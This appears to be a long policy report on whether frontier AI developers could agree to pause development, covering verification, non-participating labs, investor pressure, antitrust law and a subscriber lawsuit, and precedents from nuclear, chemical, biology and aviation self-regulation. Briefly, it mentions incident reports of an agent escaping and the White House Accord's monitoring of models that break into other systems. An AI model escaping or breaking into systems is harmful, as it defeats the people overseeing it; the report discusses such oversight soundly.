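In December 2026, companies could verify a pause in releases almost immediately. Inspectors could make a training pause at one or two willing companies reasonably credible. Nobody could yet verify a training pause across the eight or nine American and Chinese companies on Musk's list, and a pause in internal use would be even harder to verify.

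### Developers outside the agreement

A pause also gives outsiders time to catch up. If the nearest one is six months behind, a three-month pause in development halves the gap and a six-month pause closes it. Axios reported that American labs and officials feared losing the lead to China in this way, as Chinese open-weight models narrowed the gap.

Members of an agreement have some influence over an outsider. The outsider benefits from their restraint, so they can threaten to resume deployment unless it joins. But carrying out the threat would end the pause for everyone, and an outsider that expects to win the race may not believe them. A more practical rule might let members shorten the pause if an outsider comes within an agreed distance of them. They would then need a reliable measure of how far behind it is, but its public releases would show only the models it had chosen to reveal.

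Open-weight models cause a separate problem because people can keep running and modifying their copies after the developer stops. Inspecting the developer would not show what thousands of users were doing. Improving a small model also takes far less computing power than training a frontier one, so computing records might not reveal it. An agreement could ask developers not to publish the weights of new models above a certain capability, but it could do nothing about weights already public.

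Chinese developers have their own reasons for doubt. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public days before its June statement. That timing could feed existing Chinese suspicion of American calls for restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each race or pause, and notes that the leader may pause from a position of strength, while the follower is tempted to cut corners to close the gap. A pause that kept the leader ahead would offer the follower little.

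Companies outside the United States and China also have reason to object. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, complained that a few powerful labs from one country would set the limits for everybody, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thought a slowdown was possible in theory but called the necessary international cooperation "highly unrealistic". She suggested that governments could limit AI companies' access to the electricity and water that data centres need. Governments could do this without the companies' consent, but only on their own territory.

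A pause that some labs do not join can still be worthwhile if those labs are far behind or if the danger comes mainly from the most advanced models. How long the pause can safely last depends on how far behind the nearest non-participating lab is, which the participants do not control.

### Investors and the price of slowing down

When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it gained owners who may care more about growth than restraint. Fortune (2026) had noted the tension in June, when the company, then worth almost $1 trillion, called for an industry-wide pause while preparing to go public. Shareholders who expect quick returns lead management to put less weight on the next round, which makes cheating more attractive. Managers who hold a lot of stock may feel the same pressure even if no shareholder complains.

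The early market reaction shows little sign of trouble. Asianet Newsable reported that the shares rose 17% in one day and then lost momentum, and that small investors on the discussion site Stocktwits stayed "extremely bullish" in the week OpenAI proposed common limits. But posts on a trading forum are poor evidence of how large funds would react to a missed product launch, and no company had yet asked its shareholders to accept a long pause.

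Companies that have not listed also face pressure. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a credible industry-wide pause could cut the value of chip-makers and data-centre owners that never agreed to it. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, The Times of Israel reported. The delay postpones quarterly scrutiny, but OpenAI still has private investors.

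A stock market listing may also make a company's word more reliable. If a listed company announced a pause and secretly continued training, its shareholders could sue it for misleading them. That risk gives it a reason to keep its word regardless of what its competitors do. It applies only to what the company has stated publicly and precisely, which is a reason to prefer dated commitments to general ones.

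In response to worries about losing ground, Amodei wrote that under a speed limit agreed with rival states, going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" progress gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". He compared such an agreement to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Altman also accepted that safety measures would slow development and thought they were well worth the delay.

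Arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of a competitor and works at 80% of the competitor's speed. Its lead shrinks by a fifth of a month every month, so the competitor catches up after 15 months. Six months at the slower speed would shorten the lead by about five weeks. If the developer stopped completely, the competitor would catch up in three months. If both slow down by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead for as long as both keep to the agreement.

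The calculation assumes that a developer's speed does not depend on how good its current model is. If better models make research faster, a company that slows down falls behind at a growing rate and has more trouble catching up. METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before suggests that this effect had already begun to matter by November. A moderate slowdown is therefore likely to set developers back less if they agree on it before AI does most of their research.

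## Whether competition law lets rivals agree to hold back

A joint slowdown would be an agreement between competitors about how fast to develop or sell their products. Competition law exists largely to stop such agreements, and good intentions are rarely a defence. In September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, subscribers to four AI services sued the companies that sell them, alleging that the companies had made such an agreement.

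### How American courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between companies, bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, that could cover ordinary business contracts, so courts have developed two ways of applying it.

Courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, which means the agreement itself is the offence and the companies cannot defend it by pointing to its benefits. Price fixing, dividing up customers and restricting output usually fall into this group. In NCAA v. Board of Regents, a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output because such limits are so likely to harm competition. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that a coordinated pause would have the same form, since rival companies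 would agree to halt work on new models and keep them off the market.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for instance by improving their products. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Developers would much prefer this test because it would let them explain why they had paused.

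Labs that agree to pause have some chance of being judged under the rule of reason. The Court used it in the NCAA case, even though the agreement restricted output, because sports teams need common rules to have a product at all. Felstead's longer paper adds that courts may avoid automatically condemning a type of arrangement they have little experience with, and a pause triggered by failed safety tests would be new to them.

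Losing an antitrust case would be expensive, because private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If a court found that a pause had made 50 million subscribers overpay by $2 a month for six months, the loss would be $600 million and the award $1.8 billion. The Justice Department can also prosecute the worst violations as crimes. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue even if federal officials approve of the pause.

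### Safety as a defence

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided in favour of competition and that an industry could not reverse that decision for itself.

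Felstead doubts that courts would accept the argument that competition in AI is too dangerous. He thinks they might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by test results, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who were neither buyers nor sellers. Antitrust experts quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) disagree about how restrictive the 1978 case is. One thought it arguably stops courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all, while another thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation.

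Whether such an agreement is lawful depends largely on where its benefit comes from. If developers agree on a better way to test safety filters, customers get a better product, which counts as a benefit under competition law. If they agree to slow down so that safety research can catch up, the benefit comes from competing less, and that justification is very close to what the engineers argued.

The Supreme Court has also decided cases in which companies used safety standards against competitors. In American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel (1982), an executive at a company that made boiler safety devices sat on a committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He helped arrange an official-looking letter that cast doubt on the safety of a competitor's device, and his company used it to discourage customers from buying the device. The Court held the society liable. In Allied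 Tube v. Indian Head (1988), steel companies packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The Court accepted that private standards can help competition, provided that experts judge the merits and procedures keep biased members from controlling the result.

Musk's plan has no such procedures. A developer that lost sales because a competitor wrongly called its model dangerous could cite both cases. A neutral auditor would therefore make the scheme easier to defend in court, as well as making its warnings more believable.

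### The European test

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". An agreement can escape the ban if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than is indispensable, and leaves substantial competition in place. The last condition would be the hardest for a pause among all the leading developers to meet.

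The European Commission has enforced the rule on technical development in a case that involved no price fixing. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers held back an improvement that would have protected the public, whereas an AI pause would be meant to protect it. AI developers would still have to prove that difference under the four conditions.

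### Where the risk rises

The law treats the parts of a safety scheme very differently. The ratings below are rough and assume American law.

| Conduct | Risk | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Low | Details of prices, customers or launch plans |
| Sharing safety tests | Low | A promise not to sell models that fail |
| Giving a competitor pre-release access | Moderate | Letting product or sales staff see the results |
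| Each developer deciding alone after a warning | Low | Private assurances about what the others will do |
| Jointly promising to pause | High | Penalties for leaving, no end date, no link to a specific danger |
| Jointly limiting capability | High | A limit that covers models with no known danger |

An incident report can describe how an agent escaped without revealing a company's commercial plans. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal competition law, said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that their statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, the capabilities of models or the timing of releases. A developer can safely tell competitors about a flaw, but should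 not tell them that fixing it will delay its next model until March.

Felstead thinks existing legal protection for joint research would probably cover companies that develop tests together or exchange technical benchmarks. The legal position changes if the companies also agree not to sell models that fail, because the test results then determine which models reach the market.

Pre-release access raises the risk, because the tester learns what a competitor is about to sell and roughly when. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models in 2025. A wish to protect trade secrets would explain that choice equally well. Companies could reduce the risk by separating testers from the staff who set prices and plan launches, though this may be difficult in a small research team.

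A developer that holds back a model on its own does not break competition law, even if a competitor's warning persuaded it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and in Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007) the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to establish one. Conditional promises are riskier because the FTC can act against an invitation to collude even when nobody accepts it. Anthropic's statement in June that it would expect to pause if others verifiably did the same comes fairly close to an offer, although the company made it in public and called for a wider debate.

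A written agreement to pause would supply the missing element. Felstead finds Alaga and Schuett's shared-auditor version of coordinated pausing easier to defend than a direct contract, because an independent body applies objective tests. But one developer's failed test would still stop another developer's work. He also sees a problem in OpenAI's 2018 promise to help a safety-conscious competitor. OpenAI could stop competing on its own initiative, but it could hardly assist another company without that company's agreement.

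Joint limits on capability are probably the hardest to defend. *AI Pacing Agreements*, from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see such commitments as agreements to restrict output or slow innovation. A pause after a failed test responds to a particular danger, whereas a common ceiling on perplexity would stop every model that reached it, including those in which nobody had found anything wrong. Each developer could lawfully adopt the same ceiling by itself, but would have no assurance that the others would keep to it.

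The central difficulty for private pacing is that making a pause more reliable also makes it legally riskier. Felstead observes that the features competitors would rely on, such as clear commitments, checks and penalties, would also prove to a court that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A vague understanding would be safer legally, but competitors would have little reason to trust it.

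### The subscribers' lawsuit

The case filed on 18 September will test how little evidence is needed to prove an agreement. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day it appeared (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter as an earlier step. They argue that a slower pace gives subscribers less for their money.

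The plaintiffs' complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, is that competitors may not decide "among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They also accept that AI may be dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said it "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

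The public evidence of an agreement looks thin. In their replies, the executives endorsed a general idea but set no date, speed or limit. They disagreed about regulation, and the companies later stopped and restarted work on their own schedules. Altman had said that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

The plaintiffs might do better if they found private messages. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which the Third Circuit appeals court let customers sue Atlantic City casino hotels over shared pricing software. The court thought an agreement plausible because the hotels had allegedly exchanged non-public data, followed the software's recommendations and acted against their individual economic interests. Developers that tested each other's unreleased models and then gave up profitable launches could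 look similar. In 2025, however, the appeals court that covers California, where the subscribers sued, rejected a comparable case about Las Vegas hotels.

Subscribers would also have to prove that the slowdown harmed them. Legal 500 reports that another federal judge dismissed claims that Google's search agreements held back innovation, because the plaintiffs had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. The AI subscribers face the same difficulty, especially because OpenAI and Anthropic released more capable models in the weeks around the alleged agreement.

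The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to send the claims against it to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to separate the company from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling was procedural and did not settle whether anyone had broken the law.

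### Whether a pause would be a cartel

A prisoner's dilemma looks like a cartel to a competition lawyer, because cartel members also gain by holding back together. If AI companies agreed to pause deployment, some of their gain would come from a lower risk of disaster, but some might come from selling old models for longer and spending less on new ones. The companies might be unable to tell how much came from each.

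Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, shares the suspicion. He said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez of Cohere also objected to rules written "behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts thought legitimate cooperation was possible but warned that industries have long passed off anticompetitive standards as safety measures.

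Cooperation can also harm companies outside the group. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave more than 40 companies, including Google, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, exclusive access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that sharing information and best practices inside the group could violate Section 1, and that shutting out others could be an illegal refusal to deal. Google could secure its browser before smaller competitors could secure theirs. Singh also notes that OpenAI once withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous, but the large-scale harms it feared did not appear.

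Felstead fears that legal uncertainty will prevent useful safety work, while Singh fears that companies will use safety to gain an advantage without supervision. Still, both want the Justice Department to review specific projects, and both oppose a general exemption for AI companies. Unlike Singh, Felstead would also ask Congress to protect some forms of cooperation.

Several people with antitrust enforcement experience think the legal fear is overstated. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, Mondaq reported. Stanley Woodward, who now runs it, also suggested that existing law was sufficient. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers have more room for joint work than the debate about a waiver implies. OpenAI, Google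 and Anthropic had already been discussing safety for weeks without a waiver.

These replies are convincing for conversations, incident reports and tests, but they apply much less to a binding pause. Kanter himself thought that companies did not need to coordinate to make safe products. Amodei publicly asked only for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which would mainly help with conduct that is already fairly legally safe and would not cover a promise to stop training.

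The companies' behaviour in September also suggests that the law was not yet their main obstacle. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that Woodward offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said none had asked. By October the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

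A pause would look less like a cartel if it responded to a published test result, ended on a fixed date unless a neutral auditor extended it, and left prices and customers out of the agreement. It should also leave smaller developers free to release models that pose no comparable danger. These terms would help show that the companies wanted safety, but a court could still decide that an agreement to restrict output was illegal per se.

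### What official permission could cover

The quickest remedy is a business review letter. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which can reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that developers have avoided asking because a reply that declines to say would leave them more exposed than before. The department can move fast when it wants to. Singh notes that during the COVID-19 pandemic it issued several letters allowing medical suppliers to work together on protective equipment and medicines.

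A letter would suit cross-lab testing well, since the department could limit who sees the results. It would protect a pause much less. A letter states only the department's present intentions and does not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing.

General guidance has the same limit, and the agencies currently offer little of it. Their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000, included "safety zones" for agreements very unlikely to cause harm. One covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. Two of the five leading American developers might have qualified, but all five together could not have. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent.

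In February 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into new ones, and several commenters asked them to protect safety work between AI developers. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still in progress. Woodward said in September that the administration was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity statement to cover AI. Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety in mid-November, so the inquiry had apparently not settled the question.

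The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects some joint research. Courts judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the agencies can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. In the earlier example, that would reduce the award from $1.8 billion to $600 million. The act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, but excludes agreements that restrict the sale or supply of a product. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger and are transparent, temporary and open to review.

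A new antitrust exemption could go further, but the main proposals cover information sharing. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data from their systems, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an effort to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* cites a Bloomberg report that the bill included the Banks–Schiff text. As described, the proposal would help developers warn each other about threats without allowing them to agree to pause.

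Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed a special exemption and preferred guidance, which the agencies can change more easily as the technology develops. Guidance is sensible for testing and information sharing, but it cannot prevent private lawsuits, which are the largest risk for a binding pause.

Two remedies would deal with that risk more directly. Congress could require developers to stop when a model crosses a set threshold, and companies obeying that law would not be conspiring. Alternatively, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president arrange voluntary agreements with industry for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions this route as a subject for further study, and it is uncertain whether an AI pause would qualify.

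Informal encouragement from officials would not exempt an agreement between labs from antitrust law. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to raise petrol prices and had gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The White House Accord would therefore give its signatories little protection if they privately agreed to pause.

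The companies Musk has in mind could begin testing each other's models without government permission, as long as they controlled what their sales and product teams learned. They would need permission for a binding agreement to pause if they wanted to be reasonably safe from prosecution and lawsuits. American permission alone would not be enough for this group, because the European Commission would still apply Article 101 to models sold in Europe, and China's Anti-Monopoly Law also forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology.

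## How self-regulation has worked in other industries and in AI so far

Frontier developers can test each other's models and follow a common safety code without an antitrust exemption. Other industries have tried similar arrangements, with very different results. American nuclear operators have reviewed each other's plants since shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, and most people who have studied these reviews consider them a success. The chemical industry wrote a detailed code, but the companies that followed it cut pollution more slowly than those that didn't. AI developers have made joint safety promises since 2023, which is long enough to judge which of these two arrangements theirs resembles.

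### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They pay for it themselves, and every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

These companies have a direct financial interest in each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor operators share any accident costs above the damaged plant's own insurance. An operator can now owe well over $100 million per reactor, so a company with ten reactors might eventually pay more than $1 billion for an accident at another company's plant. Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of federal nuclear regulation, calls this "a suicide pact" and believes it led the industry to create INPO. But the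 sums were far smaller in 1979, and a presidential commission was also urging the industry to set and police its own standards.

About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other plants. For about two weeks they watch operators, maintenance crews and managers at work, and compare what they see with INPO's standards, which go beyond the legal minimum. They then brief the company's chief executive and grade the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. On the next visit, INPO checks whether the company has fixed the problems.

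INPO keeps the grades from the public, but at an annual conference it has shown chief executives how each company's plants scored. The head of a badly run plant therefore has to face the people who would share the cost of an accident there. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so membership is voluntary only in theory.

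James Ellis, a former head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), says INPO works partly because of grades, pressure from the industry, insurance rates, confidentiality, and independence from both its members and the regulator. Confidentiality makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes, but it prevents the public from judging whether INPO is strict enough.

American reactors run better than they used to. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported that they ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident, and that the industry had since operated at more than 90% of capacity for three years. Well-run plants break down less, so this is decent evidence of better management, but weaker evidence about the risk of a disaster. Federal regulation also became stricter in those years. Wolak and Taylor, who compared nuclear power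 with finance, credit INPO's thorough monitoring and strong incentives for part of the nuclear industry's relative success in managing risk.

### How much INPO depends on the federal regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors, keeps its own inspectors at the plants, and can shut a plant down. According to Claims Journal, the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) works because chief executives take part and its private reviews are highly critical, rather than because of federal authority or costly penalties.

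The case of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, suggests that federal authority mattered more than that. INPO pressed the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, for years to improve its management, with little success. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and top executives left in early 1988. INPO's criticism probably influenced who left and what their successors changed, but it had achieved little while the plant was allowed to run.

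Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes how the nuclear power industry transformed its safety standards after Three Mile Island, and presents self-regulation as a surprising success. The operators were hostages in the sense that a serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Good operators therefore had a reason to push bad ones to improve, and the bad ones had a reason to listen because of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

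In 1985 the regulator, the NRC, also agreed to hold off on writing its own training rules while INPO accredited the plants' training programmes, so the industry could keep control of training if it did the job well. An appeals court decided in 1990 that Congress had required binding rules, and the NRC later issued them, but INPO continued to accredit the programmes.

In nuclear power, private review has not replaced public inspection. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered replacing some of its engineering inspections with plants' self-assessments, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that these inspections look for hidden defects that the rest of the inspection programme may not reveal. Even private review and public inspection together can fail. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's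 steel lid in one place, which neither the NRC's inspections nor reviews by the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had caught.

### A chemical industry code without sanctions

In December 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that its members had to adopt. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, dates the programme to 1989 and describes it as a reaction to the industry's poor public image. Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy, out of control or inherently unsafe. The public increasingly sees frontier AI in the same way.

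The codes covered pollution, accidents, transport and relations with local communities. But companies assessed their own progress, no outsider had to confirm it, and the association did not expel members that fell behind.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members improved faster than other chemical companies. They used 1987 to 1996 data from about 3,600 facilities, which had to report their toxic chemical releases to the federal government. They adjusted each plant's releases for toxicity and compared them with those expected from a plant of its size and type, because large plants usually release more than small ones and some kinds of chemical production are dirtier than others.

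Suppose a plant releases 120 units of pollution when similar plants would release 100, which puts it 20% above the expected level. A year later it releases 110, but the expected level has fallen to 95 because the industry has become cleaner. The plant has cut its pollution by about 8%, but most of that cut matches the 5% decline across the industry, and the plant is still about 16% above the expected level.

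King and Lenox found that heavier polluters were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that the chemical industry as a whole was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). Members could therefore point to real progress, but the programme does not seem to have caused it.

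The study measured pollution, so it would have missed any improvement in preventing accidents like the one at Bhopal. It also relied on the plants' own reports, so a company that started counting its releases more carefully would have appeared to pollute more.

Lenox describes three problems that can make a programme like this fail. In adverse selection, the companies with the most to hide are the keenest to join. In moral hazard, a company makes less effort once it has joined because membership already protects its reputation. In free riding, a company benefits from the industry's better image without doing the work. All three are more likely when outsiders cannot tell good members from bad ones.

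The industry later tightened Responsible Care. A spokesman told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. He adds that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigning groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. Cunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994) had already found similar weaknesses in Responsible Care in Australia, including the difficulty of getting companies to act for the common good.

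### A research moratorium with a plan for ending it

In July 1974, leading biologists headed by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that an experiment might, for example, create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer-causing viruses. No scientist is widely known to have broken the moratorium.

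The biologists had named the experiments they wanted to stop and proposed an international meeting early the next year to discuss what should follow. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, using more secure laboratories and weaker strains of bacteria for riskier experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health made similar precautions a condition of its research grants.

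A pause is easier to accept when everyone knows in advance where and when they will meet to settle the terms for restarting. The AI developers that paused in 2026 had no such meeting scheduled.

### Boeing employees who certified Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it, but it authorises some employees of manufacturers to check designs on its behalf. This makes practical sense because the people who understand the technology best work in the industry, which is also why Musk prefers rival labs to officials.

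Boeing's 737 MAX had a new flight-control system that could push the aircraft's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing made the system much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Some Boeing employees acted on the FAA's behalf, and 39% of those who responded to an internal survey in 2016 reported feeling undue pressure. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft two days after China did and kept it grounded for 20 months. Congress then gave the agency more control over the employees who act for it.

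The FAA had full legal power to stop the aircraft throughout, but it lacked the information to know that it should. A government backstop for AI could fail in the same way if officials saw only what developers chose to share. The government would therefore still need its own testers, even if competing labs did most of the testing.

### What AI developers promised in 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. By July 2024, 16 companies had made them. The companies promised to test their models for dangers before release, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft, let outsiders report vulnerabilities, help people recognise AI-generated content, and publish what their models can and cannot do. They also promised to research AI's risks to society and to use AI on major social problems.

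*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores all 16 companies with a detailed marking scheme, based on public evidence that they kept the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

The scheme counts only what companies disclose, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so an outsider can't tell whether a company with a zero here protects its weights well or barely at all. The 16 companies scored did not include xAI, whose owner, Musk, is now proposing cross-lab testing.

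The six highest scores, all at least 60%, belonged to the members of the Frontier Model Forum. Membership may help companies keep their word, but the scores could equally reflect the members' size, the attention they get, and the fact that building frontier models is the main business of most of them. Responsible Care is a reason not to assume that membership caused the difference.

Some of the low scores also reflect bad drafting, since the commitments were often too vague to make clear what a company had to do to meet them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* identifies the more basic flaw that nobody was responsible for monitoring the companies or telling the public what they had done. More than two years later, much of their compliance remained uncertain. A separate set of voluntary commitments in 2024, on sexual images made or shared without consent,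 fixed some of these flaws.

### What they promised in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including xAI and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more signed later. The text was stricter than the American one. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and define the level of risk it considered intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model.

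The signatories promised to pause and agreed to a deadline for setting out the details. By the end of 2025, METR had counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them signatories. The other eight signatories had not published the frameworks they promised. xAI released a draft as the Paris summit opened and said a final version would follow within three months, but did not publish it until August.

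The frameworks also let each company choose its own threshold and change it later. Less than two years after the Seoul summit, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

Even companies with frameworks did not always do what others expected of them. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public but did not publish its safety documentation until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied this, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

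Companies have kept their promises better when they made them to a specific party. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the American government test their models, and they have kept doing so. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026 with CAISI, the government's testing centre, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. A government tester notices if a company doesn't submit a model, whereas a promise to the general public has no specific recipient who would notice if it were broken.

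Two years after xAI signed the safety commitments in Seoul, it got a failing grade in the most recent independent scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index. A company's signature is therefore weak evidence of its practices, which is roughly what King and Lenox found among chemical companies.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of controls:

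1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It looks in particular for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and oversees the repairs.

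The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. These measures might later become part of laws or regulations, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and the chief executives of Microsoft and the chip-maker AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

This document is more practical than the 2023 commitments because it covers training as well as release and assigns work to specific people inside each company. Its four layers are meant for finding and fixing problems, but they don't include testing by competitors, a threshold for concern, or a duty to hold a model back while the company fixes it.

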